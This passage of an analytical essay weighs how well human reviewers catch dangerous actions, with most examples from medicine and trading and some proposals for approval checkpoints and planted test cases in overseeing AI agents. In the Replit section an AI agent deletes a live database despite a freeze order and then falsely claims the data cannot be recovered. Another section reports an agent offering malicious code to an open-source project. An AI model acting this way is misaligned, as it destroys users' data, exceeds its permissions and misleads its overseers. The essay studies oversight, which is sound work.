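The last column is the override rate times the share of overrides that were wrong, assuming the graded overrides were typical. The doctors who overrode more often made about a fifth as many wrong overrides per warning. Ranking the two groups by how often they heeded the software would have put them in the wrong order.

The kidney figures come from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covered 4,120 such warnings and graded 289 overrides. Most of the justified overrides involved a patient whose kidney function had dipped temporarily. Prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the others. That may be fatigue, or the warnings may have been less useful for their patients.

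Mistaken overrides can be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction warnings in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Many unimportant warnings had already been filtered out, and doctors accepted 40% of the rest. Of 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, 68.2% were appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 34 put the patient at increased risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction, and 26 at increased risk of heart damage.

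A company could copy the method and have an expert grade a sample of its reviewers' approvals. But the method works for drug warnings because wrong overrides are common, so a few hundred cases contain dozens of them. A drug warning appears only when software has found something suspicious, whereas an agent's permission prompts are mostly for ordinary commands. A sample of approved commands may contain nothing dangerous, as with Ben.

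### Planting dangerous cases

Airports test baggage screeners by adding fictitious weapons to the X-ray images of bags. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the weapon wasn't real. The airport learns what share of the planted weapons each screener finds. Screeners also see weapons more often than they would from real bags alone, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare items.

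*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors, which it calls canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses them could take a break, rotate to other work or retrain. The paper warns that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to rate staff, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people try to score well on it. A reviewer who learned to recognize planted errors would score well but might still miss real ones.

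Planted cases should arrive during ordinary work and at a low rate, because people become more careful when a test is full of dangerous commands. The software also has to keep a planted command from running if someone approves it.

How many cases a company needs depends on what it wants to show. Suppose a reviewer has faced n planted dangers and missed none. If the true miss rate is m, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time satisfies

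(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Planted dangers, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the approximation is rough for small n. Twenty cases are enough to distinguish Ana from Ben. If she catches all 20, her catch rate is above 86%, and if he catches none, his is below 14%. It takes 300 cases to show that Ana misses fewer than 1 in 100, which is more than a year at one case per working day.

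Planted cases can also give a severity-weighted catch rate. Suppose Carl and Dina each review 50 planted cases at each of three levels of severity.

| Severity | Share of expected loss | Carl catches | Dina catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 45 | 10 |
| Serious | 30% | 30 | 25 |
| Catastrophic | 50% | 10 | 45 |
| Plain catch rate | | 57% | 53% |
| Severity-weighted catch rate | | 46% | 64% |

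Carl catches more cases, but Dina would prevent more harm. The shares of expected loss are invented, and a real company would also be guessing at them, since nobody has good loss records for AI agents. It should look at the catch rate for each severity level as well as the weighted total, because Carl's 10 out of 50 on catastrophic cases is alarming whatever the weights are.

### Fewer, weightier decisions

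If people reject plans much more readily than commands, it may be better to ask them less often and about bigger decisions. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that approval of every action is already "showing strain". They cite Microsoft's argument, in a response to a US government consultation, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, which is close to the Consensus's own proposal of set decision points. They also describe Singapore's governance framework for agents, which names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set.

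Something has to select the actions a person reviews, and the reviewer never sees the ones it misses. Suppose a program sends a person 1% of an agent's actions, including 80% of the dangerous ones. If the person catches 17% of the dangerous actions they see, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the system stops 0.8 × 0.17 = 13.6% of all dangerous actions, the same share the testers caught when they saw every prompt. The company saves 99% of the reviewing time but prevents no more harm. If the person uses some of that time to investigate and catches 60% of the dangerous actions they see, the system stops 48% of the total.

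Bengio and colleagues also say that companies can relax approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. Under the rule of three, an agent needs about 300,000 actions without a disaster to show that disasters happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions. Those actions all have to be in similar work, and somebody has to notice any disaster. An update to the underlying model weakens the earlier record, because the company is then relying on a somewhat different agent.

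Companies already have several ways to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves one abstract plan instead of each step. It also describes Devin, a coding agent with one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. Microsoft's software for building agents supports a rule that makes the agent ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold, but this rule doesn't catch confident mistakes.

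Understanding AI recommends letting the agent work in an isolated environment and reviewing the result before it takes effect, much as companies review a programmer's code. Zhong and colleagues took this approach in a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and lets the agent inspect and undo them. The system also asks the user before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because reading can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them, though a tired user might not.

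Asking people to make fewer, broader decisions doesn't always improve review. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer. They also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. Confirming only at the end also comes too late to stop anything the agent has already sent or published.

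Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control. The article sets no minimum catch rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that frameworks of this kind contain little about whether people can realistically meet such demands at each decision. Ben has a reject button and a stop button, and he may well have taken a course on automation bias.

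## Case reports: rejections that mattered and approvals that did damage

Investigators or historians who examine a single decision in detail can learn things that a log of approvals leaves out, such as what the reviewer saw, whether a refusal was binding, and what happened in places where nobody refused.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and marketed it over the counter as a sedative without side effects. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied in September 1960 to sell it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had started there a month earlier. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes her recollection that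 her supervisors chose it for a newcomer because it looked "very easy".

At that time a drug application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman) gives the deadline as 60 days, while *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives 180 days as the legal maximum. Kelsey prevented automatic approval by finding the application incomplete, because she thought the company's studies were too weak to show that the drug was safe. That winter she also read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed pain in their hands and feet after taking the drug long-term. The company complained to her superiors, but she still did not approve the application. Germany took thalidomide off the market in November 1961 because of birth defects, and the company withdrew its American application four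 months later.

Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused the drug. She refused because the evidence was poor and the drug might damage nerves. Her refusal still stopped a catastrophe, which is encouraging for reviewers who can't imagine everything that might go wrong. But the delay was valuable only because the birth defects were discovered during it, and they were discovered because other countries had approved the drug. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, compared with an estimated 17 in the United States.

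The number of American children she spared can only be estimated roughly. Germany had more than 2,500 affected babies, and scaling that to the US population, which was over three times as large, gives about 8,000. But Germans could buy the drug for about four years, while American sales would have lasted about one year before the German withdrawal. Dividing by four gives about 2,000, which may be too low because sales usually grow over time.

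The other calculation uses the American trials. Seidman reports that about 20,000 patients received thalidomide and that ten women who took it early in pregnancy had deformed babies. That is one baby for every 2,000 patients, or 500 per million. The two estimates would roughly agree if several million Americans had taken the drug.

Kelsey's refusal blocked sales but couldn't prevent those ten births, because the law let the company hand out more than 2.5 million tablets for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Doctors didn't have to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

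The refusal did little harm, since Americans only went without one more sedative. It was also reversible, while the children's injuries were permanent. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

### What the stricter rules cost

Congress responded to the near miss with the 1962 drug amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, the FDA could regulate trials, and applications no longer took effect automatically after a deadline. These rules applied to every new drug, so their drawbacks have to be weighed separately from those of Kelsey's decision, which she made under the old law.

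Peltzman, an economist, tried to measure the harm the amendments did. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

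He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and the price. All figures are for 1970:

| Effect of the amendments | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because companies introduced fewer drugs | $300–400 million |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | about $50 million |
| Money saved on ineffective drugs, on generous assumptions | $100–150 million, less than half of that after allowing for doctors' learning |
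| Net cost | equal to a 5–10% tax on $5 billion of purchases |

So the net cost is $250 million to $500 million a year. This figure leaves out disasters like thalidomide and delays to major new drugs, which Peltzman covered in a larger study. According to a sympathetic account in Reason's *Drug Regulations*, he valued preventing a typical drug disaster at about $100 million and put the cost of delaying a major advance, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, at about $1 billion. He thought such a delay was at least as likely as the prevention of a disaster.

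On these figures, the amendments would have to prevent between 2.5 and 5 disasters on the scale of thalidomide every year to offset the ordinary losses. Valuing a disaster at $1 billion would lower this to one every two to four years. But putting a higher value on each life would presumably also raise the cost of delaying streptomycin, since tuberculosis kills too. Gains from medicines can be as heavy-tailed as harms, and Peltzman's comparison includes both.

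McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the estimate in the same journal. Seidman describes a chilly reception among drug policymakers. He calls the comparison of disasters and delays highly speculative because nobody knows how many of either the amendments caused or prevented.

The estimate of waste on ineffective drugs is also doubtful. Peltzman assumed that doctors would learn within four years whether a new drug worked, and that sales of useless drugs would then fall. Sales of pre-1962 drugs hardly fell, so he concluded that little money had been wasted. But Seidman points out that doctors learn little from experience without controlled experiments and rely heavily on manufacturers for information. Sales could therefore have held steady because doctors never found out which drugs were useless.

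Peltzman checked his conclusion against the American Medical Association's evaluations. On a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of the 80 drugs evaluated from 1960–62 (20%) were ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 (about 10%) from 1964–70. This drop could be due to chance. He calculated that the waste was still much smaller than the benefits of the lost drugs.

Another weakness is that Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Thalidomide could have made drug companies more cautious even if Congress had done nothing. A comparison with Britain, where thalidomide had been on sale, is a partial check. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman's model implies a fall of about 66% for the same years. So the law probably reduced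 the number of new drugs substantially, though perhaps by less than he estimated.

Kelsey's refusal almost certainly did far more good than harm, but that doesn't mean the FDA should have become stricter about every drug. In the value equation, her decision counts as one caught harm, while the amendments also raised the number of false rejections for years afterwards.

### Citigroup's mistyped order

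On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to about $446 billion (the official figure is $444 billion), spread over 349 orders for individual shares.

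Two British regulators investigated the firm and fined it a total of £61.6 million. The main accounts are the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety.

The trader checked the order before sending it but looked at only one field, which normally showed the total value. Because a data feed had failed, the software multiplied 58 million units by a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader expected apart from the sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

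The software's *hard blocks* cancelled an order and could not be overridden by traders, while its *soft blocks* only produced a warning. At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 alerts, 65 hard blocks and 646 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override all the warnings without scrolling down. The warning for baskets over $100 million was at the bottom of the list, and it showed no total because of the failed feed.

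The trader overrode the warnings. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, or some 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders began to reach the trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on both windows. Reading 711 alerts at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
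|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled the order | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused it because of missing data or a closed market | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other automatic controls suspended it after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| It stayed active until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | – | $1.4 billion |

The rows add up to the expected 349 orders and $444 billion. In its press summary, the FCA says controls blocked $255 billion, the sum of the first two rows.

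The warnings stopped none of the orders. The hard blocks cancelled 17% of the orders, which made up 56% of the basket's value. The loss they averted was much smaller than the value of the shares they blocked. Citigroup lost $48 million on sales of $1.4 billion, or about 3.4%. If the blocked orders had sold at the same pace as the others until the trader cancelled everything, the firm would have sold about $1.8 billion more and, at that rate, lost roughly another $63 million.

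That figure is modest because the trader noticed a strange position at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10:30. If the 42 active orders had sold out over the rest of the day at the same rate of loss, they would have cost about $840 million. The loss could have been higher if prices had kept falling, or lower if other controls had taken effect. The most valuable human decision that morning was probably the late cancellation, which the trader made after seeing the consequences in another system. Neither monitoring team helped. One failed to pass on 284 alerts about large orders. The other used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team didn't email a colleague until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

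A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion, about 69 times what the London trader intended to sell. A limit that high would rarely have blocked genuine orders. London added the same limit eleven days after the accident.

The firm could have known that the warnings were weak. In August 2020, its auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders were right to override warnings. After a smaller mistake that November, a trader who had closed a similar warning window said traders saw it frequently.

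Part of the harm was reversible, since a bank can buy back, at some cost, shares it sold by mistake. But it can't undo the losses of other investors who sold during those minutes, when an index of European shares fell by just over 4%.

Citigroup's software was checking a person, whereas people usually check AI agents, but the comparison is still useful. When an order's size alone shows that it would be disastrous, an automatic limit is better than relying on a person to notice. The firm still needs people to catch harmful orders of normal size, which the limit won't stop.

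### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. According to his public posts, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database anyway. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

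Lemkin never got the chance to reject the deletion. The freeze had already prohibited it, but only as an instruction, and the agent still had permission to run the command.

Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back. It replied that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the database and that it had destroyed every earlier version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a planning mode in which the agent couldn't change anything.

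If Lemkin had believed the agent's false claim that the data was gone and rebuilt about 2,400 records by hand at five minutes each, the work would have taken about 200 hours. Wrongly believing that a backup exists is more dangerous, because a reviewer may then approve a deletion that nobody can undo.

This is one incident, so it doesn't show how often agents misjudge reversibility. But it is a warning for companies that send only irreversible actions to a person and let a model decide which actions are irreversible. A company can check whether it can recover a database by restoring a backup to a separate system before giving an agent access to the original.

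Separating the databases also protects live data more than a better prompt could, because an agent without access to that data can't delete it, even if a user approves its requests carelessly.

### A maintainer who refused malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that an AI agent in its tests had offered malicious code to an open-source project. The project's maintainer rejected it.

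Anyone can read and reuse the code of an open-source program, but its maintainers decide which contributions to include. Their rejections can be unusually valuable because one bad contribution can reach everyone who installs the next version. Suppose 50,000 companies install that version and one in 1,000 suffers $100,000 of damage. Rejecting the contribution would then prevent $5 million of harm, whereas a careful reviewer at one of those companies would protect only that company.

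A maintainer who approves malicious code by mistake can publish a corrected version within hours, but can't recall data that the bad version has already leaked.

The case shows that a person can catch malicious code from an AI agent. It gives almost no information about how often people do, since a reviewer who catches only 5% of such contributions would still sometimes catch one. It also doesn't show how selective maintainers are. Someone who rejects nearly everything from strangers would have stopped this contribution too, along with many useful ones. And a maintainer's rejection applies to only one project, so its full value depends on whether the same code could get in elsewhere.

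### What single cases can't show

People choose which decisions to write about based on how they turned out. Suppose 1,000 drug reviewers each hold up one application because the evidence is weak, and 5 of the drugs would have caused disasters. Historians will write about those 5 reviewers. At Peltzman's figure of $100 million per disaster, they prevented $500 million of harm. If each of the other 995 delays cost patients $1 million, the delays did $995 million of harm, and the reviewers' strictness was a mistake overall. If each delay cost $100,000, the total was about $100 million, and the strictness was well worth it. The five case histories would be the same in both scenarios, so readers can't tell from them whether the strictness was worthwhile.

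We can't tell from the Citigroup case how often a dismissed warning leads to a loss. The regulators published two long notices about Citigroup because one set of dismissed warnings led to a fall in the market. Other traders presumably dismissed thousands of warnings about sound orders, and the notices don't count them.

We can only infer the harm that a rejection prevented, and some inferences are much better than others. The evidence for thalidomide is unusually good because dozens of countries approved the drug and doctors counted the injured children. For Citigroup, the estimated benefit of the hard blocks depends on when the trader would have noticed the mistake. Most rejections of an agent's proposals offer no such comparison, because the rejected command never runs anywhere.

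Routine rejections also leave few traces. If the London trader had clicked "Cancel all" and typed the order again, Citigroup would have avoided the whole loss and hardly anyone would have heard about it. Published cases can't show whether such rejections account for much of the value of review or very little of it.

A company that uses AI agents has a better way to find out what refused actions would have done, at least for software. It can save every refused command and the state of the system at the time, then run a random sample of those commands on an isolated copy and record the damage. Including some approved commands would show what reviewers miss, although the sample would have to be very large to catch a rare disaster. The method doesn't work for emails to customers or other actions whose effects depend on how people outside the company react.
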